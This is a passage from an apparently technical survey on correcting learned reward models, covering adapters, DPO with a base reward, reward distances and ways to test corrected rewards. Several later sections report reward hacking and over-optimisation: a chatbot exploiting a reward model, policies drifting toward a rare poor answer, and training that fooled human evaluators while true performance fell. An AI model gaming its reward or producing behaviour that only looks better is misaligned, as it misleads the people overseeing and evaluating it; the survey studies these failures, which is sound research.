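| Reddit summaries, 100 answers per earlier user | Human | 50 | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
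| Reddit summaries, 150 answers per earlier user | Human | 50 | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | Simulated | 9 | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The simulated test favours LoRe because its users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models, the form LoRe assumes. The Reddit results come from only 20 earlier and 20 new users, and LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points when each earlier user supplied 150 answers instead of 100. The PRISM result is the most striking, because four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible outcomes and can sort users into rough types at best. Most of LoRe's information about a new user must therefore come from the 643 earlier ones.

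*One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted basis but trains the starting weights so that one or a few gradient steps are enough to adapt them to a new user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a network that takes a new person's earlier comparisons as part of its input and predicts their next choice from them, without changing any weights.

### Heads and adapters

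The same frozen representation can support a single correction for everyone. If the representation has 4,096 numbers, the correction can be a linear head with 4,096 weights, whose output is added to the old score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the head during reinforcement learning. It argues that the underlying language model has learned general representations from a very large amount of text, while the head depends entirely on the preference data and is therefore less reliable.

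A head can correct only what the representation already contains. If the network doesn't register whether a quotation is genuine, no set of head weights can penalise invented quotations. Low-rank adapters reach deeper. In a layer with a weight matrix W, an adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

W stays frozen, so removing the adapter restores the original reward model exactly. The correction is the difference between the scores with and without the adapter, but no separate network computes it. If BA starts at zero, the first predictions come from the original model alone, as with an offset.

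An adapter is therefore a form of fine-tuning with some of the advantages of a correction. *FLoRA*, described earlier, uses one to limit forgetting in robot reward models. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each user an adapter but shares the matrix B across all users, so a user's few answers determine only how far to move along common directions.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) combines several of these elements. Its score is the sum of a text-based term, weighted features of the answer, and products of the two. It also trains an adapter at the same time. The products let a feature's effect on the score depend on the text, so length can raise the score of a tutorial and lower that of a one-line translation.

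### A few human labels to correct many AI labels

A designer may have a large set of comparisons labelled by a language model and a small set labelled by people. The AI labels, which are cheap and mostly right, then serve as the base reward, and the designer uses the human labels to correct them.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies the correction to the training loss. The AI evaluator labels both a large set of pairs and the small set that humans labelled, which shows how much the loss differs between the two kinds of label. Suppose a candidate model has an average loss of 0.50 on the large set. On the small set, its average loss is 0.52 with AI labels and 0.62 with human labels. The AI labels understate the loss by 0.10, so the corrected estimate is 0.60.

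The human-labelled and AI-labelled sets may contain different kinds of answers, so the method reweights the human-labelled pairs. If each answer in a pair is twice as likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers as under the source of the human-labelled ones, the pair counts four times.

The correction is exact on average, but its precision depends on the small human-labeled set. If people and the AI evaluator agree on 90% of the pairs, the two losses are identical on those pairs, so only the other 10% contribute to the difference. If they often disagree, the correction is noisy, and the AI labels save little human labeling. *DeDPO* (2026) applied a related method to image generators and reported results as good as or better than training on human labels alone, but this doesn't show that the same would hold for text.

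### Direct preference optimisation with a base reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the usual training goal, which is to maximise the expected value of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a reference model. The second term penalises moving away from the reference, and β sets how strongly. The best policy is

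π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = h(y) + β · log Z(x), with h(y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( h(A) − h(B) ).

The language model's own probabilities now take the place of the reward model, and minimising the cross-entropy trains the policy directly.

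Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add an existing reward to this formula. In their method, MODPO, people compare answers on a new objective r₁ alone, such as helpfulness, while an existing reward r₀ measures another, such as harmlessness. The policy should maximise (1 − w) · r₀ + w · r₁. By the same steps as before, this weighted sum equals h(y) + β · log Z(x), so

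r₁(x, y) = [ h(y) − (1 − w) · r₀(x, y) + β · log Z(x) ] / w,

and the predicted choice is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [h(A) − h(B)] / w − ((1 − w) / w) · [r₀(x, A) − r₀(x, B)] ).

The term with r₀ is the margin. It has the opposite sign to the offset in a corrected reward because h is the whole combined reward, so the margin must be subtracted to leave the new objective. Suppose r₀ scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, and w is 0.5. Before training, h is zero for both answers, and the model predicts only a 12% chance that people prefer A on the new objective. If people are in fact evenly split, fitting their choices requires h(A) − h(B) = 1. With β = 0.5, the existing reward alone then makes the policy's odds of producing A rather than B about 7.4 times what they were.

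Learning a correction differs because people judge answers as a whole, so their choices reflect the base reward plus the correction, r₀ + g. The best policy for that sum has h(y) = r₀ + g, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model again gives σ( h(A) − h(B) ), which is ordinary DPO and does not contain the base reward.

The log-ratio can stand for the correction alone if the reference is a policy that already follows the base reward. Let π₀ be the best policy for r₀:

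π₀(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r₀(x, y) / β ) / Z₀(x).

Dividing the best policy for r₀ + g by π₀ cancels both π_ref and r₀, which leaves

g(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x.

The predicted choice is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r₀(x, A) − r₀(x, B) + β · log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β · log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ).

Training starts with π equal to π₀, so the correction is zero and the first predictions depend only on the base reward. In the worked pair, the model initially gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. A proof by Zhou and colleagues implies that this form can express any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. MODPO doesn't use this form, because its comparisons concern a separate objective.

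If π₀ is exactly the best policy for r₀, this loss is the same as the ordinary DPO loss with the original reference model, with training started from π₀. The base reward then affects only where training starts, unless the designer also penalises large log-ratios. If the designer used π₀ as the reference but left out the offset, the fit would wrongly treat each answer as evidence about the correction alone. It would then double-count preferences that the base reward already expresses, as the weighted sum described earlier does.

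Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs with human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and on synthetic labels. They used automatic evaluators throughout and found that its trade-offs between the two goals were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 on a second task, but it did not reduce the number of comparisons. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) later reported that existing multi-objective techniques consistently missed the best available trade-offs in its tests.

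Expressing a correction through the policy's probabilities may also make it less reliable on new answers. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that rewards derived from DPO generalised less well than separately trained reward models. They see this as a reason to keep an explicit reward model even when training with DPO.

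*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) uses "offset" differently, to mean the margin by which the preferred answer must lead the other. This margin reflects how much better the preferred answer is, and does not come from a base reward that may disagree with the person.

### Comparison with full retraining

No published experiment on language models appears to test a frozen reward model plus a learned correction against full retraining on the same human comparisons. Existing studies also change the labels, the network or the goal.

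In one run, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the same number that people had labelled for the rules. This run was slightly less safe than the one with rules and refused slightly more safe requests. They caution that the comparison isn't direct, because different people labelled the two sets. The 518 labels for the rules were also used only to tune the grader, and the weights came from thousands of synthetic answers that the reduced human run did not have. Fewer synthetic answers may have been enough, since about 300 prompts per category gave a low error rate.

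*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compared a weighted basis like LoRe's with a separate reward model for each user. With fewer than ten answers, the weighted basis scored 10–15% higher than one reward model for everyone on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, while the separate models did poorly. This supports reusing what the model has learned from other users, but it doesn't show that an additive correction is the best way to do so.

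Retraining a reward model doesn't necessarily remove the need for later corrections. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) recorded how a chatbot had exploited a reward model, then used those exploits to train a new one. The new model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. When a chatbot was trained on the new model, its reward kept rising, but its scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell. Most of the exploits in this run were new. The paper therefore adds penalties during training as it finds exploits. This resembles the repeated rounds that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for agents in simulations.

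## Testing whether the corrected reward is better

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons not used to fit the model. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the behaviour people preferred the higher return. Measuring it requires only people's answers, not a ground-truth reward or further training of the agent. But a single percentage doesn't show which rankings a correction has changed.

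### Fixes and breaks

Suppose the base reward ranks 80 of 100 held-out pairs correctly. A broad correction fixes 12 of the 20 wrong rankings but breaks 6 of the 80 right ones. A narrow correction fixes 6 and breaks none. Both corrected rewards rank 86 pairs correctly.

The broad correction fixes 60% of the base reward's errors but makes 7.5% of its correct rankings wrong. The narrow correction fixes 30% of the errors and makes none of the correct rankings wrong. If these rates held for other behaviour, the better correction would depend on how often the base reward ranks that behaviour correctly.

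| Pairs the base ranks correctly | With the broad correction | With the narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| 80 of 100 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| 95 of 100 | 90.9 | 96.5 |

In the last row, the broad correction makes the base reward worse. This case may become common as training goes on. Once the agent has stopped blocking the ramp, most of its behaviour is ordinary driving, and mean speed ranks ordinary driving well.

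Six fixes out of six changed pairs is also stronger evidence than 12 out of 18. If a correction were as likely to break a pair as to fix one, 12 or more fixes out of 18 would happen by chance about 12% of the time, and six out of six only 1.6% of the time. Both figures assume that the pairs are independent, so a test set that reuses the same few runs needs many more pairs.

Methods such as PBRR already sort their comparisons by whether the labeller's preference agrees with the base reward. The held-out pairs can be sorted the same way. Breaks are the pairs in the agreeing group that the corrected reward ranks differently from the labeller, and fixes are the pairs in the other group that it ranks the same way as the labeller. Some apparent breaks will be the labeller's mistakes, so it is worth asking a second person to judge those pairs.

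### Pairs from the newly trained policy

Held-out pairs usually come from the same policies as the training pairs, so they can miss the errors that matter most. In the first round of the traffic task, for example, a reward with the mistaken penalty on fast highway traffic can rank every pair correctly. The mistake shows up only in pairs that include runs of an agent trained with that penalty.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measured this loss of accuracy in a toy task with one state and a two-dimensional action. The reward model ranked pairs of actions from the initial policy well. As the policy changed, the model's accuracy on the policy's actions dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting the model with more weight on pairs that resembled the current policy's actions restored its accuracy on similar actions.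 Three rounds of refitting and further policy training brought the policy close to the best possible, while the standard method stopped improving.

A designer needs new test pairs after each round of training. People can compare runs of the new policy with runs of the reference policy and of the previous round's policy. The designer can add their answers to the training data for the next round, but those answers then no longer count as held out.

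### Why numerical differences mislead

In a simulation, where the ground-truth reward is known, it seems natural to subtract one reward from the other and average the squared difference. This can give a large value for two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. The standard example is shaping, which adds

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each step from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state.

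Suppose the potential is 10 for a car on the ramp and 20 for a car on the highway, and the discount is 1% per step. Merging then adds 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8 to the reward, each step of waiting on the ramp subtracts 0.1, and each step on the highway subtracts 0.2. Every reward has changed, but a car that merges at once gains 9.8 and then loses 0.2 per step forever, which comes to −10 after discounting, the same total as for a car that waits on the ramp forever.

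The terms cancel because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Over T steps the total is γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). As T grows, only the part that depends on the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that. In a run of 300 steps, about 0.5 is left over in favour of the car that merges.

The cancellation also means that shaping adds almost the same total to two complete runs from the same start, so fitting to comparisons of such runs leaves the potential largely undetermined. Two corrections with very different values may therefore be equally good.

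A small numerical difference between two rewards can be just as misleading. If a reward between −1 and 1 is multiplied by 0.001, the result differs from its negative by at most 0.002, but the two rank all behaviour in opposite orders.

### Distances between reward functions

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores shaping and scale. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation has two stages. First it removes any shaping from each reward:

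C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, independently of one another. If someone raises the potential of s, the first term falls, the average of −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, and the result stays the same. The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to

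distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 ).

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive multiplier have a distance of 0. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, no correlation gives 0.71, and a reversed reward gives 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much ground-truth return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The limit is

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ),

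where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the ground-truth reward, and K is the largest factor by which the optimal policies visit any transition more often than the sample does. If all rewards are −1 or 1 and the discount is 1%, two policies' returns can never differ by more than 200. Even in the best case, K = 1, the limit is below 200 only if the distance is under 0.125, which takes a correlation of about 0.97.

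For a base reward like mean speed, K can be very large. If blocked ramps make up one in a thousand sampled transitions but half of the agent's, K is at least 500. The EPIC distance between mean speed and the ground truth may then be small, because the two agree on nearly all of the sample, while the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Like a set of test pairs, the sample has to include the behaviour that optimisation produces.

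Another problem with using EPIC on learned rewards is that it draws S and S′ independently, so it computes rewards for impossible transitions, such as a car being on the ramp at one moment and two kilometres down the road the next. A correction network isn't trained on such transitions, so its output for them is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduces DARD, a distance that instead draws next states from a model of how the environment responds to actions. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC in simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem that a sample may contain only a small share of the possible transitions.

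The distances in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) ignore one more harmless difference between rewards. Suppose an attempt to merge succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt then has the same average as a reward of 2 for a success and 0 for a failure, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's average return. STARC distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and they give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss of return. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 for the same order to 1 for the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so 0.4 is a poor result.

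On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss of return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching STARC distance. One unsuitable norm (the formula for the size of a reward) cut EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

Estimates from samples are less reliable in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated how far several rewards were from the ground-truth reward for a simulated robot arm, on a scale from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the ground-truth reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. The rewards are ranked correctly, so such an estimate can show which of two corrections is closer to the truth, but not that either is close enough.

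All three distances need the ground-truth reward, so they can only be used in simulations. Gleave and colleagues suggest either replacing the ground truth with a reward model fitted to a much larger set of human judgments, or measuring the distances between models trained in different ways, on the assumption that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct.

### Training new policies on the finished reward

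The most direct test is to train an agent on the corrected reward and measure its return under the ground-truth reward. Both central papers rely on this test. A poor return may come from the learning algorithm, since a good reward can still be hard to optimise. An agent trained on a wrong reward can also do well by luck. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the option the person likes least.

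A good result can also depend on the history of the agent trained alongside the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze learned rewards and trained new agents on them from random starting weights. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they also varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between batches of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

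They suspect the comparisons are the cause. After long training, nearly all the recorded segments showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the difference between falling over and starting to move. A new agent needs that information, although the original agent no longer did.

A second experiment used a small world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left that room, so the data hardly covered the outer one, and single networks sometimes gave very high scores there. With a single network as the reward, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Every new agent did at least as well as the original when the reward was the average of five networks. Averaging made no difference to the original agents, so testing only those agents would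 not have shown its benefit. These results come from simple environments, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the two-room world.

A base reward should help a new agent through the early stages, where a correction fitted to later behaviour has little data. But the correction network can score early behaviour arbitrarily and spoil that guidance. The method of Cao and colleagues seems more exposed to this problem than PBRR, because its agent and correction develop together throughout, while PBRR trains a new policy in every round.

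Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the test on their repaired rewards, with three random seeds per task. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, newly initialised policies came close to the best possible return. When training continued well beyond the number of steps used during the repair, performance held up in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually declined in the insulin task.

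They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible in practice, but it weakens the claim that the reward has been repaired. In the insulin task, the corrected reward is reliable for policies trained for a certain time, but further optimisation still finds behaviour that it scores too highly. A designer who later switches to a stronger learning algorithm could reach that behaviour within the original number of steps.

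### Over-optimisation

The decline in the insulin task fits a pattern called over-optimisation, in which the reward being optimised keeps rising while actual quality peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues studied this in language models in 2022, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the learned reward in their study kept rising as the policy moved away from the initial model, while the gold reward peaked and then fell. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between the two rewards grew predictably with the strength of optimisation.

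An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how the peak arises. A language model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with a probability of 2%, and is the worst, with a true acceptability of 0.4. The reward is a weighted sum of true acceptability (60%) and a spurious score for something irrelevant (40%). If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

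When two different answers are drawn from this model, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because most pairs consist of the two common answers. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward / λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Average reward | Average acceptability | Share of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
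| None | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from the mediocre common answer to the good one. Strong optimisation concentrates probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer was originally rare. The average reward rises steadily throughout, so watching it alone would not reveal this change.

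Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. later studied ensembles of reward models as a remedy. The problem has persisted in newer work, including Wolf et al.'s tests of repeated rounds of comparisons.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried to predict the effects of a change to a reward model without training on it. The change is the new score minus the old one, which for a corrected reward is simply g. They take several answers to each prompt from the current policy and calculate how a feature of the answers, such as length, varies together with the change in score:

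expected change in the feature ≈ κ · average over prompts of Cov(feature, g).

The constant κ depends on the amount of training. If g is lower for longer answers to the same prompt, the covariance is negative and the policy should start writing shorter ones.

To test this, they retrained a reward model to make eight altered versions, which valued headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than the original did. They fixed all their forecasts in advance, then ran 54 training runs on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which its forecast was consistent, and it explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. This analysis left out two of the eight altered reward models, under a rule set beforehand, because language models trained with them wrote answers that ran to the length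 limit. On three real upgrades of the reward model, the formula explained 66% of the size of the changes.

Forecasting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the reward being optimised and a gold reward from two stronger models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast put the altered models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200 the order of those models had reversed, although the forecast order still held for the real upgrades. A short training run used to test corrections has the same weakness, because the correction that looks best after 30 steps may be among the worst after 200. A trial should therefore last about as long as the training it is meant to predict.

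### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

In tests on language models, a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of the model it is used to train. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of PPO training. Low scores roughly indicated poor results, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good chatbots. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different language model than the chatbot, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the chatbot at all. A correction can therefore add several points to a benchmark score without visibly improving the chatbot.

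Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as the ground truth. The reward models' accuracy correlated only weakly with the language models' improvement, and in some settings the correlation was negative. One reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but according to their theory, scores that are too low usually do little damage. Errors on answers the policy almost never gives also have a negligible effect at first.

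They therefore proposed a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's current average, because training generally makes such answers less likely. It usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with those results also stayed below 0.4. Weighting the pairs by how likely the policy was to give the answers did not help consistently.

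The same rule could make a count of breaks more informative, but it can miss errors that keep the agent from finding the best option. In the earlier example with four options, the agent settled on option 4, whose reward was 3, and never tried option 2, the best, because the base reward gave it a low score. That score wrongly ranks option 2 below option 3, but harm-aware accuracy does not penalize the mistake because option 3's reward of 2 is below the current average of 3.

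Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy tends to produce, according to a summary by Shang and colleagues. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 rank three answers the same way as scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, but without rescaling the second set gives a training signal only a hundredth as strong. A correction limited by tanh can cause this problem when the base reward ranks answers in reverse and the correction restores their order but not the full differences between their scores.

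A reward can score responses in the right order, with well-spaced scores, and still train a model badly. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints at once and gave half the reward for satisfying only one, so full success ranked above partial success and partial success above failure. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. When partial success earned no reward, the model could learn both.

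Accuracy is still useful despite these findings. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Frick and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of training better than the other measures the study compared. Accuracy can rule out bad corrections with little compute, but choosing between two decent ones requires training runs.

### What people judge when they compare

Nearly all of these tests use a scripted labeller or a gold reward model, so they depend on assumptions about how people choose. The usual labeller adds up the ground-truth reward in each segment and favours the higher total. The evidence that regret predicts people's choices better, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, comes from a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues. In a world without chance or discounting, the regret of a segment is

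regret = V*(first state) − [ sum of rewards + V*(last state) ],

where V*(s) is the highest return still achievable from state s. The predicted chance of preferring A to B is then σ( regret(B) − regret(A) ).

Suppose two traffic clips start from situations with V* = 20. In clip A, highway traffic moves fast while a queue builds on the ramp. In clip B, a car merges and briefly slows the others.

| | Sum of rewards | Best return still achievable | Regret |
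|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Clip B | 8 | 12 | 0 |

A person has an 88% probability of choosing A if they judge by summed reward, but a 95% probability of choosing B if they judge by regret, because the queue in A will later reduce the reward by more than the fast traffic increased it.

The two models agree on whole runs that start in the same state, if chance plays no part. No reward comes after a run ends, so the run with the higher return has the lower regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore have their scripted labeller compare whole runs. They would have preferred to label by regret, but calculating it takes too much computation in their larger tasks. In their highway task, chance does play a part, so the labels only approximate labelling by regret.

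For short segments, the difference between the models matters more for a correction than for full retraining. Minus the regret of a single step is

r(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

which is the ground-truth reward r plus a shaping term with V* as the potential. If people judge by regret and the fit assumes summed reward, full retraining learns this shaped reward, which has the same best policy. A correction has to learn

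g = [r − r₀] + V*(s′) − V*(s).

The first part may be simple, such as a penalty for waiting on the ramp. The rest depends on the future consequences of every state and is present even where the base reward is exactly right. The correction may then be as complicated as a whole reward, and learning it could take almost as many comparisons as learning a reward from scratch.

The scripted tests of Cao and colleagues can't reveal this problem because their labeller sums the ground-truth reward over 50-step segments, as the fit assumes. They show that the method works when the labeller follows the formula built into it. Their study with volunteers doesn't settle the question either, since the interface showed each segment's return and so encouraged people to judge by summed reward.

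Regret may not be the right model either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention two papers from 2026 that measure regret against the judged agent's own behaviour instead of optimal behaviour, and argue that this can represent human judgment better. Testing a method with scripted labellers that follow each model in turn would show how much its results depend on the choice of model.

Final tests by people have limits too, because training on human judgments can produce behaviour that only looks better. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which human evaluators saw an improvement of 9.4 after such training, while the oracle reward, which represented actual performance, fell by 1.8. In the traffic task, someone who watches only the highway would make the same mistake. Testers need information that the original labellers did not have, such as how many cars arrived and how long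 each journey took.
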